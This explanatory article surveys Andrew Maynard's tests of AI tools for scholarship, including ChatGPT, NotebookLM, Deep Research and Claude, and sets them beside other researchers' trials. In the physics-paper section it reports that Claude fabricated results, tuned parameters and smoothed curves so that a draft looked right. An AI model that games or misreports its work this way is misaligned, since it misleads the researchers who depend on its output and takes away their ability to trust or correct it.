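# Andrew Maynard's tests of AI tools for research and writing

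## Who Maynard is and what he tested before 2025

Andrew Maynard is a scientist, author and professor of advanced technology transitions at Arizona State University (ASU), where he directs an initiative called the Future of Being Human. He belongs to the university's Rob Walton College of Global Futures, according to *Staying human in the age of AI with Andrew Maynard*, an episode of ASU's podcast Lab Coat Optional. He studies the risks of new technologies and how people can develop them responsibly. In *Professor argues for risk-innovation framework in responsible AI advancement* (2024), ASU News' account of a seminar he gave in Washington, he asks what happens when a technology's consequences arrive faster than people can innovate their way out of them. He reports his experiments with AI mainly in a Substack newsletter, also called "The Future of Being Human", and on Modem Futura, a podcast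 he and his colleague Sean Leahy launched in October 2024.

Those experiments began with short questions to ChatGPT whose answers he already knew, and later grew much larger. In February 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research tool generated a 400-page dissertation, as Maynard recounts in *Can AI write your PhD dissertation for you?* In January 2026, he wrote an academic paper with AI.

### Language models and one person's trials

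ChatGPT is a chat program built on a large language model, an AI system that learns to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. During training, developers run passages through the model and adjust its internal numbers to make it better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. To answer a user, the model calculates which pieces are likely to follow the user's words, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

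This procedure helps explain hallucination, which is false or invented content that appears in a model's output as fact. References to scholarly papers follow a predictable form, with a title, a journal and often a link. If the training text contains many copies of a real reference, the most likely continuation is often the true one. The model can still fill in the form when there are few or no copies, and the result looks just as credible. Maynard, Maierson and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT in the Classroom*, told college instructors that nothing in ChatGPT can represent how "true" its statements are. That was a reasonable warning in early 2023, when ChatGPT answered from its training alone. Later tools search the web or draw on documents the user supplies, so the reader has sources to check the answer against.

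Researchers usually measure errors with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with agreed answers that they give to many models under the same conditions. This produces an error rate and a fair comparison between models. But benchmark designers need tasks that someone can grade consistently, and a long piece of scholarship is hard to grade. Maynard can set a whole job of the kind he does for a living, judge the result as an expert in the subject, and report how much work it took and how much it impressed him. He cannot get an error rate from one prompt on one day, however. Different wording, or a new version of the tool a month later, might have changed the outcome, and he also chooses which experiments to write about.

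A teacher writing in Scientific American had students examine 63 essays that ChatGPT had produced. All of them contained confabulations (another word for hallucinations) and errors, which most of the students had not expected. An essay gives a model many chances to make a mistake, and the figure doesn't show how many mistakes each one contained. It could have been one false sentence or a dozen.

### ChatGPT, from 2023 to early 2025

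Maynard's early tests of ChatGPT appear in the same classroom guide, a set of frequently asked questions for instructors deciding how to handle the tool. The 6 March 2023 version lists three ASU colleagues and ChatGPT as contributors. It includes three exchanges for teachers to show their students, two of them about Maynard.

In one, the user asks for Professor Andrew Maynard's three most interesting papers, with links. ChatGPT returned three titles, a short description of each, and links formatted like real PubMed Central, Wiley and ScienceDirect addresses. Two of the titles were about the social and ethical side of nanotechnology and the third was about responsible innovation, so the list looked plausible given his interests. Maynard and colleagues report that nothing in it was correct, and that a web search or a click on the links was enough to show this.

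Another exchange concerns his book *Films from the Future*, which uses twelve films to discuss emerging technologies. When asked to name them, ChatGPT listed well-known science fiction from *Gattaca* to *Arrival* and added a sentence on the themes Maynard draws from them. Only two of the titles it listed, *Minority Report* and *Ex Machina*, are in the book. The actual twelve include *Jurassic Park*, *Never Let Me Go* and *The Man in the White Suit*, an old British comedy that few people would guess. The ten wrong titles are all films that such a book might easily have covered, so someone who had not read it would have had no reason to doubt them.

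The last exchange starts with a loaded question about why Michael Crow, the president of ASU, is so interested in bees. ChatGPT's answer accepted the premise and fluently explained that Crow sees bees as a model of collective intelligence. It tied this supposed interest to the university's Global Futures Laboratory and to a "Bee Campus" program. When Maynard's group showed Crow the answer, he replied, "This logic isn't coming from me," though he could see how the tool had connected related ideas. A reader can find out in seconds that the invented papers don't exist, and can disprove the film list with a copy of the book. The answer about bees is harder to disprove because it mixes real institutions with a motive that only Crow could deny.

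The compilers picked these examples because ChatGPT failed, so the examples show what the failures looked like but not how common they were. Maynard and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT's citations were fictitious "more often than not", but they gave no count. They advised treating every citation with suspicion until someone had validated it, and using the tool to generate and refine ideas while the student did the research and critical thinking. Under one of their sample course policies, adapted from the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, students should assume that any number or fact from ChatGPT is wrong unless they know the answer or can check it, and should expect the tool to work best on topics they already understand. When Maynard asks about his own papers and book, he is about as well placed as anyone to judge the answers.

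The guide was also an experiment in writing with AI. Its compilers say they developed many of the answers with ChatGPT, which they credit by name, but they do not mark which answers it drafted or include the prompts. Students under the Mollick policy must disclose more, adding a paragraph on what they used the tool for and which prompts they gave it. Some of the guide's answers on risks to learning read like the "generic, cookie-cutter" prose it warns against. Several are structured as "firstly", "secondly", "thirdly" and "finally", and make much the same point about critical thinking.

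The classroom exercises are more inventive. In one, the teacher asks ChatGPT to imagine the world in 100 years and gets a handful of short scenarios. The class then narrows the request, for example to life on Mars, and gets five new scenarios. Students split into five groups, and each group develops one scenario into a story. In another exercise, ChatGPT pretends to be the planet Mars while the students play twenty questions with it. Invented details do little harm in the story exercise, because the students want material to work on and nobody will cite the output.

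In the summer of 2023, Maynard taught undergraduates a course in prompt engineering, the craft of wording requests so that a model returns something useful. That autumn, in *A quick update, with lots of AI stuff and some exciting events*, he pointed readers to an article reflecting on the course, headlined "If you're obsessed with ChatGPT's accuracy, you're missing the point". He was optimistic about what text-based AI could do for learning, provided that people did not get stuck in narrow debates based on conventional ideas of what AI should do.

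Six months earlier, he had been telling instructors to distrust every citation. The two positions are compatible in teaching, because a student who catches ChatGPT in an error and has to work out why it is wrong may learn more than one who receives a correct answer. The headline is harder to defend for research, because readers of a paper rely on its author to have already done the checking, and an invented reference that gets through has no educational value.

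His next substantial statement on the subject was an interview, Richardson, Oster and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence, Responsible Innovation, and the Future of Humanity with Andrew Maynard* (2024). It appeared in the January 2024 issue of the education journal TechTrends, in a column on technology and creativity for which the same team had already interviewed Mollick. Mishra, one of the interviewers and a friend of Maynard's, announced it in December in *Andrew Maynard on AI, Responsible Innovation & The Future of Humanity* (2023). Mishra lists among its topics collaboration between people and machines and the need to give a wider range of people a say in how technology develops. He found Maynard balanced and optimistic, and also serious about the gravity of the decisions ahead. The interview, which took place between Maynard's experiments, shows that he saw promise in working with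 AI well before he tried to produce scholarship with it.

Maynard returned to the classroom guide about two years after the first version. ASU Future of Being Human's website quotes him as saying he updated the questions "after two years of procrastinating", partly because he could not find anything better. Around the same time, he complained that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, depicted academics as men, most of them white. Then, shortly before Deep Research came out, he asked ChatGPT to write three video games. ASU Future of Being Human's notice of the trial, *I asked ChatGPT to create three video games*, presents it as a test of "conversational coding", in which a person with no programming experience gets working code by asking for it in ordinary language. Maynard thought AI was making such experiments easier than ever, but left open how much this mattered.

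He also gave ChatGPT a literary task, asking in "ChatGPT as Author Part 1: The Story" whether it could write a passable novel. Failure is less clear-cut in a novel than in a game. Someone who cannot read code can still see that a game does not run, but whether a novel is "passable" depends on who is reading and how far they get.

### NotebookLM and the synthetic podcast

In late 2024 Maynard and Leahy turned to NotebookLM, a research and note-taking tool that Google released in 2023. Users upload files, videos or web links and ask questions about them, and NotebookLM answers in text, with citations to the material. In September 2024 Google added Audio Overview, which turns the same material into a podcast-style conversation between two synthetic voices.

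In *Will AI Audio Replace Podcasts?* (Feltman and Parshall, 2024), Steven Johnson, the editorial director of Google Labs, explains the process. The user uploads sources and presses a button, which sends Gemini, Google's language model, a long set of instructions that Google's staff wrote and the user does not see. Gemini has to find the most interesting things in the material, explain them in an engaging way, and use helpful metaphors for anything complicated. The instructions also set the tone, which is cheerful by default whatever the subject. The result is a conversation of about ten minutes between two hosts, with breaths, filler words and giggles. By December 2024 users could add their own requests, and Johnson had tried this by having the hosts insult one of his articles.

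This recipe can make the output less accurate in two ways. If asked for the most interesting things, the model may leave out what the documents' author thought essential. Asking for metaphors means asking for material that the documents do not contain. Parshall, a science journalist, found that the analogies in her own Audio Overviews were usually "almost right", and she could not find them anywhere else on the internet.

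Maynard and Leahy discussed NotebookLM in the first half of the Modem Futura episode *Daydreaming of digital notebooks and virtual artificial worlds*, before moving on to virtual worlds and robots. According to the official summary, they talked about its ability to turn documents into engaging audio and the difficulty of telling what is true in AI-generated content. They wanted listeners to engage critically with such tools, and they were excited about the possibilities for learning and innovation. As podcasters, they were well placed to judge how convincingly NotebookLM imitated a podcast, but judging whether a particular recording is faithful to its sources takes someone who knows those sources and listens to the end.

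The innovation team at Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, did that with its own blog. In DW Innovation's *The new world of AI-generated... ...everything*, Alexander Plaum and Mirko Lorenz describe playing the first couple of minutes at a staff meeting, where most of the team smiled and was impressed. A longer, more critical session went less well. The hosts never mentioned data-driven journalism, although the blog had existed for 12 years and covered much more than AI. Their idea of virtual reality, with people in headsets all day, was dated and matched none of the team's current projects. They jumped between articles, repeated themselves, and towards the end used stock lines such as "it's not a silver bullet!" Plaum and Lorenz acknowledged that they had used the standard settings and that the audio had taken no time to make.

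Parshall had a similar experience with a dense physics paper on nuclear clocks, which she had needed several days and about four scientists to understand. The Audio Overview was oversimplified but broadly right for roughly two thirds of its length. The hosts then talked nonsense for two minutes about what they called "Einstein stuff". She also sent the linguist Emily Bender an Audio Overview of one of Bender's own papers. Bender objected mostly to the emphasis, because the hosts had presented a small case study of a Brazilian language as a great experiment. Anjana Susarla, who studies responsible AI at Michigan State University, was impressed by the Audio Overview of one of her studies. She called the software an "incredible tool", though she worried about bias and copyright.

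The experts disagreed about quality, and four or five recordings from the autumn of 2024 are too few to show how often the tool went wrong. But the people who found faults had written the source material or studied it closely, and in two cases there was little sign of trouble in the opening minutes. Someone who listens to an Audio Overview instead of reading the source doesn't have that knowledge. Johnson himself advised Feltman and Parshall to use NotebookLM's text answers for facts, since those come with citations, and to treat the audio as looser and more entertaining.

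## The dissertation generated with Deep Research, February 2025

On 2 February 2025, OpenAI announced Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that searches the web over many steps and then writes a long report with citations. Maynard was discussing it on Modem Futura by 11 February, and that month he asked it to write a complete PhD dissertation, a much larger job than anything he had tried with ChatGPT or NotebookLM.

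### How Deep Research works

ChatGPT could already answer in seconds, sometimes with a few web links, but Deep Research took minutes because it searched repeatedly before writing its report. In *Hands on with Deep Research*, Leon Furze describes asking both for a report on classroom methods for autistic students. The standard model, GPT-4o, quickly gave him a brief report with five sources, two from Wikipedia. Deep Research first asked which region, subject and age group he had in mind, then searched for eight minutes, displaying its steps in a side panel, and produced 12,000 words.

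Deep Research searches in a loop. The model draws up a plan and writes a search query, then software runs the query and adds text from the results to the model's input. The model can use this text to decide what to do next, such as following up a name that appeared in one of the pages or revising the plan. When it has gathered enough, it writes the report and puts links beside the claims. *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an extension of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents and passes them to the model before it answers. Deep Research uses the open internet instead of a fixed collection.

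A model that looks up sources is less likely to invent references, but it still can, and it can write a sentence that does not match the page linked beside it. Deep Research could not read articles behind a paywall, which excluded much of the scholarly literature. The University of Sydney (2025) warned within days of the launch that the tool made things up and did not distinguish authoritative sources from unreliable ones.

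At first, Deep Research was available only to people in the United States with a $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro account, VentureBeat reported. It ran on o3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and was the only way to use the full-sized version, according to Hyperdimensional's *Knowledge Navigator*. It scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of more than 3,000 questions across hundreds of subjects, which Deutsche Bank described as twice the score of any predecessor. But exam scores are weak evidence of whether a model can sustain an argument for hundreds of pages.

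### Four days and 400 pages

Maynard wrote his first post on the tool, "Does OpenAI's Deep Research signal the end of human-only scholarship?", the day after he got access. In his summary of the post on Arizona State University's *Deep Research* page, he said he was beginning to wonder when people would see scholarship without AI as an anachronism. This is a milder idea than the headline suggests, since calculators made working out statistics by hand an anachronism without ending scholarship.

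Maynard had been using Deep Research as many early users did, for fairly short reports and papers. He says it left him "somewhat overawed" despite its flaws, and he wanted to know how much further he could push it. People with early access were already comparing its output with a doctoral student's, so a dissertation was the obvious next thing to try. Ethan Mollick, whose course policy Maynard had adapted in 2023, wrote of one report that he would have been satisfied to get something like it from a beginning PhD student.

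Four days later Maynard was finishing the formatting of a 400-page document. He posted it publicly with an account of the process, and wrote that "for all its flaws" it "blew me away".

At a typical 250 to 300 words per page, 400 pages come to roughly 100,000 words. The longest Deep Research report Furze describes was 16,000 words, so Maynard almost certainly had to build the dissertation from a series of runs. He would have had to decide what each part covered and tell the model enough about the earlier parts to stop it from repeating or contradicting them. Furze's eight minutes also suggest that waiting for the model took up only a small part of the four days. Maynard calls the dissertation "created by Deep Research". That is a fair description of the prose, but he probably contributed more to the dissertation than the phrase implies.

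Maynard wrote while he was still formatting the dissertation, so "blew me away" is best read as a first impression, though an informed one. Reading 400 pages at two minutes a page takes over 13 hours, and checking the references would take far longer. A university would also normally require an original contribution to knowledge and have examiners question the candidate, who would struggle to answer without having done the reading. Deep Research could not run an experiment or interview anybody, so it had to work from existing material.

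He was less impressed on the podcast. In *Artisanal Intellectual*, the 11 February episode, Leahy and Maynard (2025) discussed the frustrations of using AI tools for academic work and suggested "much needed" improvements to Deep Research. They also asked, as a provocation, what it would mean if the tool could write a dissertation. In another episode, *AI: the Medium is the Message*, they credited Deep Research with speeding up research but noted its limitations, particularly with citations.

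*The Legacy of Early 21st-Century Academia* (Maynard, 2025), a document from two months later, illustrates those limitations. In it, scholars in the year 2100 look back at today's universities. Maynard conceived and outlined the document, Deep Research drafted it, and he reviewed and edited the result. It includes a notice telling readers to check critical facts for themselves. Its overview of early 21st-century academic culture runs to more than three pages but links to only four web pages, three of them about ASU president Michael Crow. The overview also mentions a 2010 article in The Economist that likened modern research to a Ponzi scheme, but the link goes to a later journal article.

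Further on, a sentence credits Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru with early work on bias in facial recognition. Both of its links lead to a Guardian story about Geoffrey Hinton raising his estimate of the odds that AI will wipe out humanity. A citation is source-faithful when the cited document says what the text claims it says, and a story about Hinton's forecast is unlikely to support a claim about facial recognition. Speculation about 2100 does not need to be referenced as thoroughly as a thesis, and Maynard may have cared more about the scenarios. Still, the editor missed these links despite knowing the tool's weaknesses and having far fewer than 400 pages to check.

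### What other testers found

Ong and colleagues, of University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital, ran the most careful of the trials. They asked four tools for a complete review article on a subject they know well, oculomics, which is the study of what the eye can reveal about the health of the rest of the body. They drafted a loose prompt and had GPT-4o improve it. When the output left out landmark papers, they added a list of essential references to the prompt. Gemini's review was well organised but shallow, and Perplexity's was too general to be much use. Manus, an AI agent, appeared to cite close to 300 papers, but many were missing from its reference list. OpenAI's Deep Research did best by a clear margin.

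Ong and colleagues then gave its unedited reviews to experts and non-experts to read independently. The experts judged citation accuracy, factual correctness, structure, coherence and depth, while the non-experts gave an overall impression. Ong and colleagues describe these judgments without giving scores or the number of readers, so the results show what kinds of strengths and faults people noticed but not how large they were.

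The non-experts struggled to tell the AI's article from one that a person had written. The experts were impressed too. One thought it a good first draft that a mid-tier journal would probably accept, and another remarked that most human reviews of this type are worse. But they also found errors that had not looked suspicious to the non-experts. The AI's article cited articles that do not exist, some of them credited to real researchers, and real articles with slightly altered titles. It also described clinical trials that never took place and wrongly stated that no AI device for oculomics had regulatory approval.

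Supplying a reference list reduced the number of invented references, though the model then printed only a shortened list. Many claims had no citation, and this was more noticeable towards the end of longer articles. That is worrying for anyone generating a dissertation, although splitting the job into shorter runs might help. In several places Deep Research also paraphrased an older review when it should have used the original study. The link for the Economist remark in Maynard's report has the same weakness.

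Furze was well placed to judge Deep Research because he was three years into a PhD and had rewritten his own literature review many times. He asked it to review the same topic, teachers who write and digital writing, and did not penalize it for being unable to read paywalled papers. It returned 16,000 words that included some of the field's seminal papers. But the review consisted of description and summary, left quotations unexplained, and didn't show why one study mattered more than another. He thought students should learn to avoid these faults as undergraduates, or by the end of a master's at the latest. He still rated Deep Research well above GPT-4o and its rivals for the quality of its sources and the accuracy of its results.

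In *The shallowness of Deep Research*, Adam Kucharski, who models epidemics, describes asking the tool to collect published measurements of antibody levels after vaccination against one variant of the COVID-19 virus, put them into a standard machine-readable table, and plot them over time. He knew his own group's paper from the year before was an obvious place to start because it came with hundreds of such measurements. He found the resulting table "somewhat underwhelming". The written summary was acceptable as an overview of a few papers, but he had not asked for one. He compared current systems to "a rather lazy – and ultimately unsuccessful – PhD applicant", but said he might use the tool to check whether he had missed anything.

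A reader commenting on *Is Deep Research deep?*, a Crooked Timber post by the economist John Quiggin, quoted figures from the search-analytics company Ahrefs. Of all the web addresses that ChatGPT cited, 2.38% led to a missing page, against a baseline of 0.84%. The figures cover ChatGPT generally, not just Deep Research. They also measure only broken links, which are the easiest citation fault to count and the most harmless, since anyone who clicks on one finds out at once. Readers have to open a working link and read the page to discover that it goes to the wrong story.

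### Why the verdicts differ

These testers disagree less than their tone suggests. Nearly all of them found Deep Research better than earlier tools, and nearly all found it weak on analysis. Much of their remaining disagreement comes from the different tasks they gave it. A reader replying to Kucharski guessed that it would be much better at narrative literature reviews than at gathering data, and the other trials fit that guess. A study missing from a narrative review leaves no visible gap, but missing measurements were the whole problem with Kucharski's table.

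The field matters because fields differ in how much of their material is free to read. Furze's report on autism drew on good material that Australian charities and government bodies had put online, and he found its recommendations mostly solid. In medicine, more of the evidence is behind paywalls, and a wrong statement about a clinical trial can do harm. Maynard writes about technology and society, where much of the discussion is in reports, interviews and essays on the open web, so Deep Research was likely to look better there than in immunology.

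Testers also compared the tool with different things. Hyperdimensional's author had wanted such a machine for decades and was "stunned, overjoyed" and a little wistful. Furze and Kucharski compared it with their own work and could see what was missing. Maynard was surprised partly by the scale. Few people can write 400 pages in four days, so the length is impressive, but Deutsche Bank noted from the launch tests that a task that takes a person longer is not necessarily harder for the model. Once a tool can write one competent summary of the literature, writing 20 more is mostly a matter of time and money. Combining them into an original argument is harder, and expert readers found the tool weakest at this, even in single articles.

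### The artisanal intellectual

Maynard responded with an essay, "The Artisanal Intellectual in the Age of AI", on how AI is forcing people to rethink the value of human intellectual labor. His report from 2100 quotes the definition of an artisanal intellectual as "someone who thinks without using AI" and has an annex on the idea, drafted by Deep Research. The annex compares such scholars to craftspeople who choose hand tools over power tools for the sake of control and mastery. Handmade goods gained prestige once factories could make similar things cheaply, and handmade scholarship might do the same. Unlike the definition, the annex also includes people who use AI a little.

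The comparison with crafts contains two arguments. One, about the product, is that readers may come to trust or admire work more because a person made it. This is plausible for an essay or a work of history, where readers want to know how a particular person sees the subject. The argument is weaker for a review of drug side effects, because a doctor wants the review to be right and has little reason to care how hard it was to write.

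The other argument is that scholars may lose the ability to read critically and reason if a machine does both for them. The annex says surveys found that many academics feared this, but it cites none. Leahy and Maynard made a similar point in the podcast when they stressed the value of "the knowledge-seeking journey itself". They drew on the philosopher Martin Heidegger's idea of *Gestell*, or enframing, the habit of seeing everything as a stock of resources to be used. A scholar who thinks this way might treat the literature as raw material for the next report and no longer read it to find out what is true.

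The second argument is stronger when the scholar is still a student. The Conversation's *A PhD is an apprenticeship in research* (2026) observes that many academics scoffed when OpenAI described its GPT-5 model as having "PhD-level" intelligence, yet now routinely use such tools much as they might once have relied on PhD students. Students learned from those jobs, but when a professor gives a literature search to ChatGPT, nobody gets better at searching.

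Kucharski had made the same case a year earlier. His group trains PhD students to improve, not to keep producing papers as good as their first. An AI scientist that always needed close supervision would be a poor substitute, even if its first paper were as good as a student's. Ong and colleagues likewise regard a thesis as arguably a byproduct of learning to think critically. By that standard, Maynard's trial showed that a machine could generate something resembling a thesis, but it could not show whether anyone had learned to do research.

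Some academics have acted on this view. In *I am no longer chairing defenses* (2025), a researcher refuses to sit on committees for students who use generative AI for their writing. The researcher concedes that the dominance of English in science is unfair to people who grew up speaking another language, including everyone currently in the lab, but argues that correcting grammar is quick compared with teaching someone to write well. In a working paper, the economist Johan Fourie suggests a less drastic rule, that authors write their own account before using AI, which still helps those who struggle with English. He argues that people who let AI put a problem into words for the first time may end up with a better text but weaker judgment, though he admits that the evidence is uneven.

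Times Higher Education's *In the AI era* argues that human struggle is not the point of research, now that a tool can match or exceed some of the results. It makes an exception for new researchers, who still need to wrestle with the literature and learn from failure. This seems the right place to draw the line, but it leaves a practical difficulty. Experienced researchers can safely delegate more than beginners can, but they gained their experience by doing the work. The experts who spotted the imaginary trials in the oculomics review could do so because they had spent years on the subject.

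The tools have also improved. Generative History's *No more muddling through*, a 2026 piece about history teaching, reports that in autumn 2025 the best models could write capable but boring papers and could not cite page numbers, even when given the PDFs. It says that AI can now carry out the research process as well. If so, students' notes and drafts will no longer prove that they did the work.

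Mishra (2026), in *Dissertation in a day*, gives an example of what an experienced academic can do with the newer tools. He started in Frankfurt airport on a Wednesday, using Anthropic's Claude to analyse 2.6 million words from the archive of a series he co-hosts. By Sunday night he had a thematic analysis with a reproducible method, an interactive website and an open data archive. A friend called it "a dissertation done over a weekend" and reckoned it would normally take a graduate student months. Mishra knew the archive as a co-host and had long experience of research, so he was well placed to notice if a theme was wrong. A doctoral student with the same software could have produced the same analysis by Sunday, but would have missed the months of work that teach a researcher to judge its quality.

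## Writing an academic paper with AI, 2025–2026

In August 2025, Maynard (2025) set out to develop a prompt that would get ChatGPT to draw useful learning insights from the long, meandering conversations students have with AI. A week earlier, he had urged teachers to stop asking students for their original prompts, because he doubted they were much use. A full conversation is more revealing because it shows where the student questioned an answer and where they simply accepted it. Few teachers have time to read a whole class's conversations, but ChatGPT can process them in minutes. A teacher who relies on its summary still has to read some of the conversations to check whether the summary includes what matters.

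### A book drafted with Claude

Maynard was also writing a book with AI, together with the venture capitalist Jeffrey Abbott. *AI and the Art of Being Human*, published in October 2025, is a practical guide to living with the technology. It is built around invented characters, such as a startup founder in Munich and an art teacher in Singapore. Abbott and Maynard created these characters' stories with AI because they wanted to experience for themselves what they were writing about.

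Abbott and Maynard spent months on the book. They used ChatGPT to capture their ideas and map out a possible structure, then drafted with Anthropic's Claude. They gave Claude detailed plans for each chapter and a "shared compass" of where they wanted the book to go, and the drafts had to combine both their voices. They found the process "at times deeply frustrating", but it also brought moments of revelation. They attribute these moments to the AI's ability to reflect their own ideas back at them, and deny that it was better or more knowledgeable than they were. They also distinguish the book from something "churned out by ChatGPT over a weekend", a description that fits Maynard's four-day dissertation fairly well.

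On the copyright page, Abbott and Maynard say they have checked their facts and sources, and they take responsibility for any errors. But a fact-check can miss a faulty explanation, and the opening story contains one. In it, a chatbot completes the Munich founder's pitch with a figure that her company has kept secret and a revenue target from her private notes. Abbott and Maynard explain that the chatbot was not reading her mind but matching patterns in millions of similar documents. Pattern matching could produce the tone of a pitch, but not a secret number. They warn that a later part of the scene, in which the chatbot reconstructs a childhood memory, may be beyond current AI. Their explanation of the pitch reads smoothly but doesn't account for what happened, and a reader cannot tell whether Claude or one of the two men wrote it.

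### How Maynard wrote the January 2026 paper

On 11 January 2026, Maynard posted a 15-page paper, *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, on arXiv, a site where researchers share work before peer review. It proposes that people may trust chatbots too readily because fluency and helpfulness take effort for a person but almost none for a machine. He described the writing process in a newsletter post, "I cracked and wrote an academic paper using AI. Here's what I learned". The word "cracked" suggests that he had been resisting, even though he had already generated a 400-page dissertation. That dissertation was a demonstration that no university was going to examine, whereas a paper under his own name joins the literature that other scholars cite. Mishra called the process "fascinating" in *Honest Non-Signals* (2026), and less than a month after the paper appeared he was using its main concept in his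 own essay.

The paper closes with a three-sentence statement on AI use. Maynard says he developed the core concepts himself, including the hypothesis, its basis in psychological theory and the mechanisms he proposes. He used Claude 4.5 as "a research and writing assistant throughout the drafting process". He then independently verified all the concepts, claims and citations, as well as the final text.

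He had divided the work in much the same way for his report from the year 2100, though it carried a notice that readers should check critical facts themselves. In the January paper, he takes responsibility for the checking. He also credits AI differently than he did in 2023, when his classroom guide listed ChatGPT as a contributor. Claude is not an author of the paper, and Maynard describes its part in the writing only in the closing statement.

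The statement contains no prompts, and Maynard doesn't mark which passages Claude drafted. Given what he had told teachers in August, he may have thought the prompts would add little. A record of the conversations would have been more useful, because "research assistant" could mean that Claude tracked down page numbers, or that it suggested most of the literature and the objections to the argument. Readers can't judge how much of the thinking Maynard did alone without knowing which it was.

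His claim to have checked the citations holds up at a basic level. All 18 of the paper's references appear in the text, and every work he cites in the text is on the reference list. Manus failed to match citations and references this way in the oculomics trial.

A complete reference list doesn't guarantee that each citation represents its source accurately. Maynard writes that fluency makes statements seem truer and that this effect "persists despite explicit warnings". He cites a 2017 article by Nadarevic and Aßfalg, whose subtitle is "Warnings reduce the repetition-based truth effect". The citation is defensible, since a reduced effect can still persist, but a reader of Maynard's paper would probably conclude that warnings don't help, while the article's title emphasizes that they do. The difference matters because Maynard's paper ends by asking whether people can learn to be more careful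 with AI. Nadarevic and Aßfalg were also studying repetition, which makes a statement easier to process because people have met it before. Polished prose may work in a similar way, but that is a further inference.

Elsewhere, the paper says that "subsequent research has expanded our understanding" of how people hand mental work to digital tools, but gives no reference or finding. The sentence may be left over from a citation Maynard removed, or it may be padding. He also often denies making one claim, then says "rather" and makes another. This pattern is common in chatbot writing, but many academics use it too.

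These are small faults, and papers written without AI have them too. Maynard is also careful about his evidence. For example, when he cites a study linking frequent AI use to weaker critical thinking, he points out that weaker critical thinking could instead lead people to use AI more. A second version of *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* has the same abstract, so he has evidently not changed his main claims.

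His assurance that he verified the concepts is harder to assess. Maynard speculates in the paper that experts who work closely with AI may catch its technical mistakes but miss its influence on how they frame a problem. He is such an expert himself, so if he is right, his checking is more reliable for the references than for the ideas.

### Physics and economics papers written with AI

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, wrote a paper with Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the same Claude 4.5 generation, and had far more trouble with it. His subject was resummation, a technique for adding up a long series of terms in a calculation when the first few don't give a reliable answer. He guided the model through work that included calculations, code, numerical checks and drafting, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Opus 4.5 used in supervised theoretical physics research workflow*.

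Claw Times reports that Schwartz found the problems when he read the 20-page first draft closely. Claude had adjusted parameters to make the plots match expectations instead of looking for the underlying error. It had also fabricated results, dropped uncertainty contributions it considered too large, and smoothed curves to make them look more professional. Schwartz wrote that it "faked results, hoping I wouldn't notice". When he confronted it, Claude replied that it had been "just masking the problem".

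This reply is weak evidence of what Claude had been doing. Mishra argues that a chatbot that apologizes when challenged is producing the text that usually follows an accusation, without having examined its own behavior. The draft itself is better evidence. Schwartz could judge it because quantum field theory is his specialty, but a reader without that training would have seen tidy curves that agreed with the theory.

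Schwartz estimated that he spent roughly 60 hours on the project. He still says in *Vibe physics* that this may be the most important paper he has ever written, "not for the physics, but for the method". He believes there is no going back, and says of one advance that it "wasn't true three months ago". His enthusiasm and his complaints are both credible. Claude could do much of the work, but he could not trust any of it until he had checked it.

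Maynard's paper was safer in one respect because it proposes a hypothesis and reports no new data, so Claude had no measurements to invent or curves to smooth. But Schwartz could check a suspicious result by redoing the calculation, and Maynard had no equivalent way to check a conceptual argument. If Claude suggested a weak step and Maynard found it persuasive, the paper would show no obvious sign of the mistake.

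In *Reflections on Vibe Researching*, the economist Joshua Gans describes taking "a fairly non-serious" idea he had long had and trying to produce a publishable paper in less than an hour with o1-pro, an OpenAI model released in late 2024. He succeeded, and *Economics Letters* published the paper. Gans says it is far from great and that he could now improve it markedly. Over roughly the next year, he made more serious attempts at AI-first research.

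The hour does not include the time Gans had already spent with the idea, or his training in recognizing ideas that a journal would accept. A beginner with the same model might have produced a paper just as quickly and had it rejected. The experiment is more informative about journals. Readers usually take publication as a sign that somebody thought the work was worth a lot of effort, but Gans did not think this paper was.

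### When light edits change the meaning

Maynard and Gans both distinguish their own ideas from the text that AI helped to write. But Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) found that language models change a writer's meaning even when asked only for light edits, so ideas and text are harder to separate than they seem. A scholar who writes every sentence and then has a model tidy the grammar may end up with different claims.

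An AI model could easily distort Maynard's paper while editing it, because so much of the paper depends on the word "may". He argues that chatbots may bypass people's defenses and that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable. If a model deleted one "may" to make a sentence more direct, it would turn a speculation into a finding. The new sentence would be grammatical and plausible, so an author checking for mistakes could easily miss it. To catch the change, the author would have to compare the sentence with what he had meant to say, which is much easier if he wrote that down before using the model.

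### The dispute over AI-written scholarship

Some scholars would not accept any of these papers as legitimate. *My Adventure in AI-Assisted “Writing” and Detection* (2026), an essay on the international law blog Opinio Juris, ranks uses of AI on a ten-level scale. Level 6 is planning a paper's structure, level 7 is commenting on a written draft, level 8 is substantial rewriting, level 9 is drafting passages for the paper, and level 10 is writing the whole paper from a prompt, sources or general instructions.

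The essay's author, a self-described traditionalist, accepts only the first three levels. He often asks ChatGPT for an annotated bibliography. He tolerates AI summaries of sources but warns that people who rely on them will not understand what they cite. He considers levels 4 to 9 research misconduct, and the top three levels potential plagiarism as well. On this scale, the structure Abbott and Maynard mapped out in ChatGPT for their book is level 6, and Claude's drafts are level 9. Gans's one-hour paper is close to level 10.

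The scale is useful because "written with AI" can mean so many things, but the essay draws the line too low. At level 7, the AI does what colleagues and editors have always done, and scholars thank those people in the acknowledgments. If a colleague's comments are acceptable, the objection to Claude's can't be that they are outside help. AI use is also hard to call misconduct when the author has disclosed it and checked the result, since nobody has deceived the reader. The essay has a stronger case against AI rewriting and drafting. It can use Abdulhai and colleagues' finding to argue, without relying on tradition, that an author who hands over the wording may lose control of the claims.

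Johan Fourie takes nearly the opposite view in his working paper *Writing Is Not Thinking* (2026). If writing and thinking are separate, a scholar can delegate the writing and keep the thinking. His rule that authors write their own account before using AI rests on this distinction. He also wants institutions to protect the practice that builds judgment and to remove language barriers that keep good evidence out of the literature.

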